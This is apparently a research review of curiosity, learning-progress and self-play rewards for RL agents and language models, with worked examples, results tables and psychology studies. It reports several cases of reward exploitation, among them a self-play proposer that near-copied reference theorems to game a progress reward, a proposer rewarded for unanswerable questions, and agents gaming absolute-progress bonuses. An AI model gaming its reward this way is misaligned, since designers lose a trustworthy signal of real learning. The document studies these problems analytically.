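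Under two rewards for improbable observations, every optimal policy skips the inspection, whatever the discount factor. A count bonus gives the same result over any run of at least 64 steps, because the display keeps producing varied observations. With discounted information gain, every optimal policy inspects. An agent that watches the alarm forever gains the same two bits on average as one that inspects, but gains them later, so without discounting an agent has no reason to prefer inspecting.

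### Subtracting the noise

If the trouble comes from the variance term, a designer can try to subtract it. The aleatoric mapping agents of Mavor-Parker and colleagues use a network with two outputs, one for the next observation and one for the variance of the error it expects. The bonus, averaged over the parts of the observation, is

(s′ − ŝ)² − ησ̂²,

where σ̂² is the predicted variance and η is a weight chosen by the designer.

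Once the model has learned all it can about a random event with variance σ², and predicts that variance correctly, the average bonus is (1 − η)σ². For a fair coin scored 1 or 0, that is 0.25 per toss with η = 0, zero with η = 1 and −0.25 with η = 2. The weight η therefore determines whether the agent is drawn to randomness, indifferent to it or averse to it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues used η = 1 in a gridworld but η = 2 in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, so their game-playing agents may have avoided noise because it was penalized, not just because it was no longer rewarded.

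In the gridworld, one otherwise useless action filled about half of the next observation with random numbers. An ordinary prediction-error agent explored far fewer states when this action was available, while the aleatoric mapping agent was almost unaffected. In the two video games, an extra action replaced the game screen with a picture from a large photo collection. The aleatoric mapping agent did best when this action was available. RND did better than the aleatoric mapping agent without the action, but got stuck on the pictures when the action was available. Each new picture is unfamiliar, so RND keeps giving a bonus until the pictures run out or the network has learned enough of them. With only two possible outcomes, as in a coin flip, both would soon become familiar and the bonus would fade.

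In the Atari game Bank Heist, the player drives a getaway car through mazes, and the banks move to random places whenever the car leaves a maze and comes back. An agent given a bonus for prediction error was trapped by this randomness and learned to drive in and out continually while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also could not predict. This happened to earn many points, because new banks sometimes appeared right on top of the car. A version that subtracted variance from the bonus explored more of the maze but scored worse, so the score is a poor guide to whether a bonus has trapped an agent.

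This fix depends on a good estimate of the variance, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues warn that such estimates can be unreliable in unfamiliar territory, which is where a curious agent goes. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) trains a separate network, the critic, to predict the error that will remain once the model has finished learning. The agent's reward is the current error minus this estimate. The critic has to learn only how hard an event is to predict, which is easier than predicting the event, so it can steer the agent away from noise early in training. In a deliberately minimal gridworld test with both learnable and random transitions, agents with this bonus trained more accurate models, and trained them faster, than agents with prediction-error, count or RND bonuses. As recently as 2025, Hou and colleagues, who propose a bonus for learning progress instead, described noisy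 televisions as an open problem.

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes noise in the environment from the agent's ignorance of it. It also recommends exploration bonuses that fall to zero once the agent understands how its environment works, so that they do not bias its final policy.

### Information gain beside the lava

Information gain seems like an ideal bonus because, in theory, it rewards only learning and ignores random outcomes such as coin tosses. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) tested it in a gridworld with ordinary floor, slippery ice on which the agent could not control where it ended up, and lava that killed it. To reach the largest open area, the agent could take a shortcut across the ice or a longer but more reliable route. It received no extrinsic reward. Each agent had five runs of 10,000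 steps.

The information-gain agent discovered the most states, but it often died because it kept returning to the ice to learn how it would slip, and slipped into the lava. On ordinary floor a move always has the same result, so the agent soon has nothing left to learn. On ice each slip shifts the estimated odds a little, so the bonus lasts longer. The agent went near the lava because the ice there took longest to learn, not because it was seeking danger.

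By contrast, an agent rewarded for empowerment, which is roughly how much its actions determine what happens next, never left its starting point and so never died. Adding the two rewards together worked better than using either alone. The agent explored most of the grid, avoided places once it had recognised that it could not control them, and discovered more states per death.

Mantiuk and colleagues also tested Dreamer, an agent that learns a compressed description of the world from pixels. The combined reward helped there too, though less clearly. With information gain alone, in an environment with randomly moving walls, Dreamer fixated on the walls and seldom reached the goal. This may be because the formula for information gain compares Dreamer's estimate of the next state before and after it sees the next observation. For a fair coin, that estimate goes from even odds to certainty on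 every toss, a change of one bit, even when Dreamer has nothing left to learn about the coin. So a designer who wants an agent to ignore noise should check whether its "information gain" measures a change in beliefs about how the world works or only surprise at the latest outcome.

Even a bonus for changes in beliefs can lead an agent to learn less. Viteri and colleagues consider four hidden bits, where one option reveals all four at once and another reveals three of them one at a time. Information gain is four bits for the first option and three for the second. But if the bonus is the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities, the agent earns 1.875 from the first option and 3 from the second, so it prefers the second and leaves one bit unknown.

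### Skulls, laser gates and game over

The best-known sign that curiosity might attract an agent to danger comes from Burda and colleagues' RND experiments. Once the agent had collected all the points it could get reliably, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. It behaved similarly in Pitfall!, another Atari game. Burda and colleagues tentatively suggest that dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience, which would keep the curiosity bonus high.

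The bonus recorded during one successful episode fits this explanation. It spiked when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or got past a difficult obstacle, though it also spiked when the agent picked up an object. Dying also lost this agent little reward, because it had few points left to collect and, in the main runs, bonuses earned after game over still counted toward its return.

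**The skull finding is an observation of how an agent played, not a measured risk premium.** Nobody offered the agent a choice between a sure number of points and a gamble, or compared the skull with a harmless object that moved the same way. A moving object produces many different screens, so the agent might have found a harmless one just as rewarding. To test whether the danger or the movement made the skull rewarding, an experimenter could make the skull harmless without changing how it looks or moves, retrain the agent, and see whether it still jumps.

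Burda and colleagues directly tested how the treatment of game over affects exploration. In their example, Alice attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room in a video game. She will probably fail, but then she only has to replay the familiar part. A standard agent in her place would lose all its future return at game over, which might make it overly risk-averse. So they let the bonus part of the return carry on into the next game.

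Suppose the previous section's agent earns its steady bonus, worth 10 in total at a discount factor of 0.99, only at the edge of known territory. If the return continues after game over, an agent that dies loses only the bonus it misses on the way back, instead of all 10. That loss is about 1 if it has to retrace 10 familiar steps, and about 6.3 if it has to retrace 100. Death therefore still reduces the agent's return, especially late in a long game.

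When agents played Montezuma's Revenge with no reward for points, they found more rooms if the curiosity bonus carried on after game over. One run found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level. When agents were also rewarded for points, they still found more rooms this way, but the difference was smaller and the average score was about the same. These results fit the argument about Alice, although the experiments measured rooms and points, not willingness to risk death.

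The extrinsic return still stopped at game over, because otherwise an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, deliberately die, and repeat. To combine the two kinds of return, the algorithm had to estimate future points and future bonus separately and then add the estimates.

Curiosity can also keep an agent alive. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues removed the game-over signal from the agents' returns, so death was treated like any other transition between states. The agents still learned to avoid it, because it sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the pattern of remaining bricks grows more complicated as play continues, and losing the last life restores the original wall. An agent with a prediction-error bonus therefore tries to stay alive to see the more complicated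 patterns. Whether such an agent looks bold or timid depends on where the unfamiliar or unpredictable states are. In Montezuma's Revenge, many of them may be next to a deadly skull, so the same bonus could draw the agent toward danger.

A designer can also use the same signal to produce caution. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a driving system that measures curiosity by prediction error but gives no reward for it. Instead, the error lowers the threshold at which a safety mechanism steps in:

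threshold = τ_max − ρ × (τ_max − τ_min)

Here ρ is the normalised recent prediction error. If the limits are 0.2 and 0.8, the threshold falls from 0.8 when ρ is 0, on a familiar road, to 0.2 when ρ is 1, in situations the model predicts very badly. The system therefore intervenes sooner when its predictions are worse.

### An agent that must try everything

The experiments don't show whether a better method could explore thoroughly and stay safe. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that no method can do both under one demanding definition of thoroughness.

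An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, the value of its policy approaches that of the best policy available from its current situation. The agent can meet this standard even if it makes mistakes. For example, an agent that has fallen into an inescapable pit counts as optimal once it does as well as any agent could in the pit.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the theorem also assumes that, in the true environment, no course of action brings the agent ever closer to receiving the maximum forever. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption No Heaven. Under this assumption, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities with more than a negligible chance of bringing it about. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either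 destroyed or unable to get itself destroyed. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world with no way to destroy itself would have lost much of its ability to act.

The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose that in some recurring situation it stops trying a course of action after a finite number of attempts. A computer could simulate another environment that matches the real one so far but gives maximal reward forever after one more attempt. The agent can't tell which environment it is in and must approach optimal behaviour in both, so it can never stop trying that course of action for good. Suppose also that each attempt has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent. The chance of surviving k attempts is then at most (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 0.001, this chance is below 1% by 5,000 attempts, and it approaches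 zero because the number of attempts has no limit. A weaker form of optimality, which only has to hold on average over time, gives a slightly weaker result.

The usual reply is that practical agents need not be asymptotically optimal. The agents in the experiments above have no such guarantee, so the theorem does not imply that they will die. Cohen and colleagues themselves give an example of an agent that sensibly stops exploring. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other either gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever, and the agent at first considers these two possibilities equally likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, and values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the chance that it will ever give a reward is only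 about 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, which is less than the 0.5 from the other action. An agent that maximises expected return under its beliefs therefore stops trying, even though it may miss a permanent reward of 1.

Under Cohen's forum post on *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one reader asked why he did not recommend agents of this kind. Cohen replied that how much they explore depends entirely on their prior beliefs, and that almost any policy is optimal under some prior. Such an agent makes a less extreme trade-off between learning and safety, but nothing ensures that it makes the right one. Another reader objected that people already know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so they don't need to test everything. Cohen answered that people are only pretty sure of this, and that more realistic uncertainty still forces a choice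 between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

Cohen prefers that an agent leave exploration to someone it can trust. Mentee, the agent he and his colleagues propose, is more likely to hand control to a mentor when it expects to gain more information by doing so. The mentor then decides which risks to take. Otherwise, Mentee acts on what it already believes. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and that its chance of handing over control falls to zero. In a simple simulation with a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. However, it is only as safe as the mentor's choices, and the mentor has to be available for as long as Mentee still has much to learn.

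## Learning-progress rewards and the choice of difficulty

A learning-progress reward depends on the agent's improvement, unlike a curiosity reward. It therefore favours tasks of a certain difficulty, and that difficulty changes as the agent learns.

### Progress on four tasks

Let C(t) be the agent's competence at a task at time t, usually its success rate p. Learning progress over a window of length N is the change

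LP = C(t) − C(t − N).

Designers want to know how much the agent would improve with more practice. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) explain in *MAGELLAN* that designers can't observe this in advance, so they assume that recent progress will continue. Some measure progress as the signed change in performance, and others use the absolute value of that change.

| Task | Success rate, before and now | Signed progress | Absolute progress |
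|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.98, 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Improving | 0.30, 0.45 | +0.15 | 0.15 |
| Impossible | 0.02, 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Being forgotten | 0.80, 0.65 | −0.15 | 0.15 |

The signed version ranks the improving task first and the forgotten task last, below even the impossible one. The absolute version ranks the improving and forgotten tasks as tied for first. Both rank the mastered and impossible tasks equally.

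CURIOUS, a system that learns to control a robot arm, uses absolute learning progress to choose which task to practise. With probability ε it chooses at random, and otherwise it chooses in proportion to absolute progress. If ε is 0.2, it would spend 45% of its practice on the improving task, 45% on the forgotten one and 5% on each of the others. If it used signed progress instead and counted negative values as zero, the improving task would get 85% and the forgotten one only 5%.

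Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that an agent should return to a task when its performance drops, because it may be forgetting the skill or the task may have changed. They cite an experiment in which the share of people's responses that were exploratory rose from 5% to 40% within a few trials of a change in the task. In another study, on arithmetic, absolute progress explained people's behaviour better than signed progress did. But the theory leaves the question open, since *The Curious U* points out that several mechanisms count as learning progress.

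An agent rewarded for the absolute value of its learning progress can collect reward indefinitely by forgetting and relearning the same skill. If its competence falls from 0.80 to 0.65 and then recovers, it earns 0.15 twice. Signed progress over the same cycle adds up to zero. Without discounting, the signed rewards from successive windows always add up to final competence minus initial competence, so a task can never yield more than 1 in total. The problem matters less in systems like CURIOUS, where progress only determines which goal the agent practises and the agent still gets its reward for reaching the goal.

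### Doing well and getting better

Psychologists often say that people need to feel competent, which could mean wanting to do well or wanting to improve. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, 2025) matches four meanings of this need to reward formulas from reinforcement learning: having an effect on the world, using a skill, performing a task well, and strengthening or broadening one's skills.

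An agent rewarded only for performing well would favour easy tasks, ranking the four by current success rate: mastered (0.98), being forgotten (0.65), improving (0.45), impossible (0.02). An agent rewarded for signed progress would choose the improving task, even though it currently fails there more often than not, because this reward favours tasks the agent is in the middle of learning. The paper, which is conceptual and reports no experiments, also shows that one formula can have several meanings, since learning progress both measures growth and identifies tasks suited to the agent's level of skill. So we can't tell which reward an agent was trained on from its choice of a moderately hard task.

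The preferred difficulty changes because the agent eventually runs out of progress to make on a task. Once its performance on the improving task reaches 0.98, that task gives no more reward, and the agent turns to another. By then, the agent may have started to improve at a task that used to be impossible, because it has learned a skill the task requires.

The success rate at which an agent learns fastest depends on the shape of its learning curve. If the success rate p follows an S-shaped logistic curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, its rate of change is proportional to p(1 − p), so progress is fastest at p = 0.5. If each hour of practice instead removes a fixed share of the remaining failures, the rate of change is proportional to 1 − p, and progress is fastest at the beginning. Designers use both expressions as rewards, as described below, but each approximates learning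 progress well only if the learning curve has the matching shape.

### Telling progress from luck

An agent estimates its success rate from a limited number of attempts, so luck can look like progress. Suppose it guesses coin tosses and compares its last 20 guesses with the 20 before. Its true success rate is always 0.5, but the two measured rates differ by 0.125 on average, which is nearly as much as the real progress on the improving task. With 100 guesses in each group, the average difference is still 0.056. Signed differences cancel out over time but absolute differences do not, so an agent rewarded for absolute progress over a short window may keep playing a game of chance. The impossible task from the table is less likely to hold the agent in this way, because at a success rate of 0.02 the average difference over 20 attempts is only about 0.03.

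Hou and colleagues apply learning progress to prediction, where the noisy television is the standard test. Their reward for each observation is

expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model.

A second network learns to predict the first term. Because the errors are in logarithms, the agent earns the same reward for equal proportional improvements. Cutting the error from 0.5 to 0.4 earns about 0.22, as does cutting it from 0.05 to 0.04. Television static is as hard to predict after training as before, so the agent earns nothing from it on average. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, Hou and colleagues prove that the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

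In the first test, one image of a digit always led to the same image, and another led to a random digit. The learning-progress reward for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. The rewards of the aleatoric mapping agent, which subtracts an estimate of the noise, took about 400 steps to reach zero and differed between the two images until then. EDT, a bonus that rewards situations unlike those the agent remembers from the current episode, kept giving the random digits a higher reward.

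The next test was a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit and no extrinsic reward. The learning-progress agent visited 1,434 places on average when the middle room had a wall of static, and 1,340 when standing idle brought up a random photograph, more than any other method in both cases. Without noise, EDT visited slightly more places than the learning-progress agent, 1,276 to about 1,269.

Robustness to noise came with a greater loss of noise-free coverage in MountainCar, where the agent drives a car in a valley. Without noise, the learning-progress agent covered 77% of the possible positions and speeds, compared with 91% for an agent rewarded for disagreement among several models. Adding an action that produced random observations cut these figures to 67% and 61%. Each figure is an average of only five runs, and the learning-progress runs varied widely, so that agent's six-point lead with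 noise is uncertain, but the disagreement agent's 30-point drop is much clearer.

When rewarded with game points as well as its bonus, the learning-progress agent had the best score in four of six tests on Atari games, and adding noise changed its scores by less than 5%. In Montezuma's Revenge it began to score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed at least 40 million. The learning-progress agent's bonus faded as it ran out of things to learn and jumped when it entered a new part of the game.

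### Predicting progress on goals the agent has hardly tried

Measuring progress is harder when there are thousands of goals. Gaven and colleagues trained a small, 248-million-parameter language model to act in Little-Zoo, a text world where an agent picks up objects, grows plants and feeds animals. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible because the scene lacked something necessary, such as water for a plant. Only 0.1% involved raising a carnivore, the hardest kind of goal. Over 500,000 training episodes, an agent that divided its attempts equally among the goals would try each one about 20 times, which is too few to measure a change in success rate reliably.

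MAGELLAN solves this by predicting competence from the wording of the goal. A second copy of the language model processes the goal, and a small network turns the model's internal representation of it into a success probability. Both learn from the results of recent episodes. The system also stores earlier versions of the predictor and estimates progress as the absolute difference between the current and an earlier version's predictions for the same goal. Goals with similar meanings have similar representations, so success at one raises the predicted success probability for the others. On goals the agent had never practised, the predicted success rate was off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately.

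An agent that chose goals this way reached a success rate of at least 90% on every kind of achievable goal, while agents that chose at random or tracked goals separately did not. An agent whose designers had sorted the goals into groups in advance learned faster, mainly because all the impossible goals were in one group that it could quickly dismiss.

A learning-progress reward cannot guide an agent that is not improving at any goal. Gaven and colleagues replaced all the goals when the agent had mastered the easier kinds and was not improving at the rest. MAGELLAN then had no advantage over other methods of estimating progress, because the agent first had to find something it could improve at. When they replaced the goals while the agent was learning to raise carnivores, MAGELLAN identified the new carnivore goals as similar to the old ones, and the agent kept learning. Gaven and colleagues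 warn against extending these results to real-world settings, because the model was small and the environment was tightly controlled.

### What people choose to practise

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people track their progress. In the experiment, 382 people each made 250 free choices among four families of cartoon monsters. After each choice, they guessed which of two foods a monster liked and learned the answer. Three families followed rules of increasing complexity. In the fourth, the answer was random, so nobody could do better than 50% in the long run. Half the participants were told to learn as much as possible for a test, and the other half could do as they liked.

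The participants who expected a test spent 37% of their choices on the random family, more than on any other. Those without a test preferred the easiest family. Ten and colleagues then fitted each person's choices with a formula for the appeal of a family,

appeal = w₁ × percent correct + w₂ × learning progress,

using the person's last 15 guesses in that family. For more than 70% of people, this fitted better than either term alone, so success rate and progress both seem to matter.

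The two terms led people to different kinds of hard task. Some participants mainly chose families in which they made many mistakes, and spent much of their time on the random one. Others mainly followed progress, and 64% of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of the mistake-seekers. Ten and colleagues sorted people into these groups afterwards, so following progress may not have caused the better results. Poli, Meyer and Mars likewise found, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, that people stayed longer in an environment when they made more progress there.

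None of this measures willingness to gamble. Ten and colleagues paid every participant $1 regardless of performance, so a wrong guess cost nothing.

### Language models that set their own tasks

In self-play training, a proposer writes tasks and a solver attempts them. The proposer and solver may be separate language models or one model in both roles. The proposer's reward usually depends on the solver's success rate, which is easier to measure than its progress. Three formulas for this reward are common.

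- Learnability is p(1 − p). The psychologist John Atkinson used the same expression in his theory of achievement, which the next section covers.
- Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, which falls in a straight line on either side of 0.5.
- Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use 1 − p, but give zero if all of the solver's attempts succeed or all fail, since the solver learns little from such a task.

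| Proposer's reward | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnability | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| R-Zero | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Absolute Zero, if some but not all attempts succeed | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Learnability and the R-Zero reward always rank tasks in the same order if the success rates are known, but they can differ when the proposer is unsure how hard a task will be. Suppose one task has a success rate p that is certain to be 0.3, and another has a p that is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. Learnability gives 0.21 for the first and an average of 0.17 for the second, so the proposer prefers the predictable task. The R-Zero reward gives 0.6 for the first and averages 0.6 for the second. The choice of formula can therefore create an aversion to uncertain difficulty, separate from the preference for middling difficulty.

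R-Zero has no answer key, so its p measures the solver's consistency rather than its success rate. The solver answers each question ten times, and p is the share of answers that match the most common one. If the proposer asks for the result of a coin toss and the solver says heads or tails at random, the more common answer makes up about 62% of the ten on average, and the proposer earns about 0.75 out of a possible 1. The proposer can thus earn a high reward for an unanswerable question, much as an agent can earn a prediction-error bonus for watching static on a television.

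Training with R-Zero raised the average mathematics score of a model with 4 billion parameters by about 6.5 points. The questions also got harder. Huang and colleagues graded one fixed version of the solver against GPT-4o's answers, and its accuracy fell from 59% on questions from the first round to 47% on questions from the third. Over the same rounds, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%, so the solver was learning from a growing share of wrong answers. With further rounds, models of every size got worse, although wrong answers alone did not explain when the decline began. The difficulty came from the proposer's prompt as well as the reward, since the prompt asked for problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve.

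### The number of attempts sets the difficulty

When the solver almost never manages a task, all its attempts often fail, and an Absolute Zero proposer then gets no reward. The table alone suggests that the proposer should look for such tasks, but the average reward takes these failures into account.

Suppose the solver makes k independent attempts, each with success rate p. Without the special cases, the average reward would be 1 − p. If every attempt succeeds, 1 minus the measured success rate is already zero, so that special case changes nothing. If every attempt fails, the rule replaces a reward of 1 with a reward of 0. This happens with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the average reward is

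(1 − p) − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the success rate at which it peaks:

p = 1 − k^(−1/(k−1)).

| Attempts per task (k) | Success rate the proposer prefers |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.26 |
| 16 | 0.17 |
| 64 | 0.06 |

With two attempts, the formula reduces to p(1 − p), which is learnability. With eight attempts, the average reward peaks at 0.65 when p is about 0.26, and is 0.47 at p = 0.1, 0.50 at p = 0.5 and 0.10 at p = 0.9. **A designer who raises the number of attempts to measure success more accurately also makes the proposer prefer harder tasks.** Learnability does not have this side effect, because its average when computed from k attempts is p(1 − p) multiplied by 1 − 1/k, which still peaks at p = 0.5.

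Other details of the reward also change which success rate the proposer prefers. If the proposer receives −0.5 instead of zero when the solver succeeds on all or none of its eight attempts, the preferred rate rises from 0.26 to about 0.30. In Absolute Zero, one model plays both roles, but each response earns only the reward for its own role, so the proposer gets no credit for the solver's successes. If the proposer also earned the solver's average reward of p, its total would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is highest for tasks that the solver always gets right.

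*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) uses a much flatter reward. For arithmetic and algebra, the proposer earns 1 if some but not all of the solver's answers agree, and 0 otherwise. If the same rule counted correct answers over eight attempts, the average reward would be 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is 0.57 at p = 0.1 or 0.9, but at least 0.94 between 0.3 and 0.7, so the proposer would avoid very easy and very hard problems but have little incentive to choose among the rest. Self-play with this reward raised a small model's accuracy on three-digit multiplication from 79% to 95%, and on linear equations from 44% to 60%.

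### Is the middle the best place to learn?

Huang and colleagues justify a peak at 0.5 with a mathematical bound. The distance between the solver's current policy and the best one, measured by KL divergence, is at least proportional to p(1 − p). This guarantees some room for improvement on tasks of medium difficulty, but it does not show that harder tasks have less, because the true distance may be well above the lower bound.

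Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, put the R-Zero formula, which peaks at a success rate of one half, into Absolute Zero and left the rest of the system unchanged. Final validation accuracy fell by 2%. They conclude that R-Zero's gains come from other parts of its design. The result counts against the idea that a success rate of one half is always the best target, but it does not establish that harder tasks are better in general. It is one comparison in one system, and the study was limited to models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

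A deeper objection is that two tasks with the same success rate can teach very different things. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on R-Zero to train models that use tools with images, argues that R-Zero's reward measures only how confused the solver is. A confusing question may not require a tool. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the proposer writes mathematical optimisation problems and earns a higher reward for problems with informative structure. This worked better than a reward based on the solver's success rate.

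The most direct remedy is to measure progress itself. SOAR, a method by Sundaram and colleagues, trains a copy of the solver on a group of proposed tasks, tests it on reference problems, and rewards the proposer for the gain in accuracy. This takes a lot of compute, because every group needs its own training run.

*CompassPlay* (2026) estimates the gain without the extra training. The gradient of a model's loss gives the direction in which to change its parameters to reduce the loss. CompassPlay computes one gradient, g, for a proposed task with a verified solution, and another, g_ref, for a set of reference problems. A small training step of size η on the proposed task lowers the loss on the reference problems by about

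η × (g · g_ref).

The dot product also grows with the length of g, so CompassPlay uses the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The proposer earns close to 1 if practice on its task would move the solver in the direction that helps on the reference problems, about 0 if the directions are unrelated, and a negative amount if practice would make the solver worse at those problems. The reward still applies only to tasks that the solver gets right on some but not all attempts, so it still broadly favors intermediate difficulty.

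The main experiment used a coding model with 7 billion parameters and took 32 mathematics problems as the reference. Average accuracy was:

| Training | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| Solver only | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Absolute Zero's difficulty reward | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| CompassPlay | 58.4% | 50.4% |

The solver-only figures, from a single run, suggest that the difficulty reward contributed little. Training the proposer with it added about 2 points in coding and nothing in mathematics. CompassPlay scored 1.5 and 2.7 points higher than the difficulty reward, averaged over three runs each. Part of this gain reflects extra computing, since CompassPlay took 95 GPU-hours and the difficulty reward 71. With about 69 GPU-hours each, the gains were 1.0 and 0.7 points. CompassPlay also had the advantage of the reference problems, which the difficulty reward does not use.

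In a second experiment, on proving theorems, rewarding estimated progress created a new shortcut. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and that theorem was also the reference, so the easiest way to match the reference's gradient was to copy the theorem. By the 75th round of training, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty reduced the share of near-copies to below 0.5%. With that change, CompassPlay needed 40% less computing to solve as many theorems as the difficulty reward did in 150 rounds, though each method had only one run.

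### Why a taste for even odds is not a taste for lotteries

A proposer trained on learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate, keeps choosing tasks that the solver fails half the time. Its reward depends on the success rate, not on the result of any one attempt, so this choice doesn't show a preference for risk. If p is 0.5, learnability is 0.25 whether the next attempt succeeds or fails. The choice can look like risk-seeking because p(1 − p) is also the variance of a result scored 1 for success and 0 for failure.

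The match between learnability and variance also depends on every task having the same prize. If success pays a prize of z points, the variance is z²p(1 − p), so doubling the prize quadruples the variance and leaves learnability unchanged. Now compare lotteries that all pay 1 point on average:

| Chance of winning | Prize | Variance | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
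| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

An agent that liked variance would choose the long shot in the first row, while one that liked a success rate of one half would choose the second row. Practice also separates the two preferences, because it raises p but doesn't improve a lottery's odds. When p reaches 0.9, the proposer moves on to harder tasks.

A learnability bonus can still draw an agent into a game of chance if the designer counts the game as a task. Guessing coin tosses has a constant success rate of 0.5, so the agent would get the maximum bonus of 0.25 every time, even though there is nothing to learn. A reward for learning progress, measured accurately, would be zero. An agent that gave up points to keep guessing would look risk-seeking only because of the learnability bonus, like the coin-watching agent in the first section.

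The experiments with R-Zero, Absolute Zero and CompassPlay measured accuracy in mathematics, coding and theorem proving, not choices between gambles. They do not show whether a model trained to propose tasks that are solved about half the time also prefers such tasks when it is not proposing them, or whether models without this training have a similar preference.

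## Achievement rewards and the chance of success

Like many achievement rewards, a psychological theory from 1957 treats success as worth more when it is less likely. The theory was meant to explain why some people choose moderately hard tasks while others choose trivial or hopeless ones.

### Atkinson's model

Atkinson (1957), in *Motivational Determinants of Risk-Taking Behavior*, gives each person two stable motives, a motive to succeed (Ms) and a motive to avoid failure (Mf). He assumes that success at a task is worth 1 − p, because people take more pride in doing something hard. Failure is worth −p, because it is more embarrassing to fail at something easy. Here p is the person's own estimate of the chance of success. Multiplying each value by its probability and by the matching motive gives the pull of the task:

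Ms × p × (1 − p) + Mf × (1 − p) × (−p) = (Ms − Mf) × p(1 − p).

This has the same shape as learnability, but the factor in front can be negative.

| Agent | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms = 3, Mf = 1 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Ms = 1, Mf = 3 | −0.18 | −0.50 | −0.18 |

The first agent picks the task of medium difficulty. The second dislikes all three tasks, especially the medium one, and declines them all if it can. It picks a very easy or very hard task only when it has to pick something, so a test of such an agent gives different results depending on whether the agent is allowed to decline.

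The model also predicts how choices change with experience. When the first agent succeeds at a task with p = 0.5, the task's p rises and a harder task becomes more attractive. If it fails at a task with p = 0.8, p moves towards 0.5 and that task becomes more attractive. If the second agent fails at its easiest task and p drops from 0.9 to 0.8, the pull of that task falls from −0.18 to −0.32. The agent then switches to the hardest task, whose pull is still −0.18. An observer could mistake this switch for a new preference for difficult tasks.

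### What people did with rings, bets and aircraft dials

The psychologist David McClelland let five-year-olds throw rings at a peg from any distance they liked. Atkinson reports that children with a strong achievement motive more often threw from a moderate distance. The others more often stood very close to the peg, or so far away that they had almost no chance of success.

In 1960, Atkinson and a colleague, Litwin, gave 45 people ten throws each from up to 15 feet. They measured the two motives separately and divided people into four groups. Merrick (2011), in *A Computational Model of Achievement Motivation for Artificial Agents*, gives the share of choices at each range:

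| Motive to succeed | Motive to avoid failure | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 11% | 82% | 7% |
| High | High | 26% | 60% | 14% |
| Low | Low | 18% | 58% | 24% |
| Low | High | 32% | 48% | 20% |

According to a textbook chapter, Macmillan's *Achievement Needs*, people had about an even chance of success from 8 to 10 feet, which lies in the middle range. The groups differed in the direction Atkinson predicted. But even the people in the bottom row chose the middle range more than either extreme, although it covers only about a third of the distances. This may be because the tests compare people with one another, so someone who scores high on fear of failure may still have a stronger motive to succeed than to avoid failure.

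Atkinson and his colleagues also offered people bets with equal average winnings, such as a sure 30 cents or a one-in-six chance of $1.80. People with a strong achievement motive chose bets with a two, three or four in six chance of winning more often than other people did. They also preferred middling odds in a shuffleboard game. This is evidence that a preference for tasks of middling difficulty can carry over to pure gambling, at least in people. It differs from a preference for variance, which would favour the one-in-six chance of $1.80.

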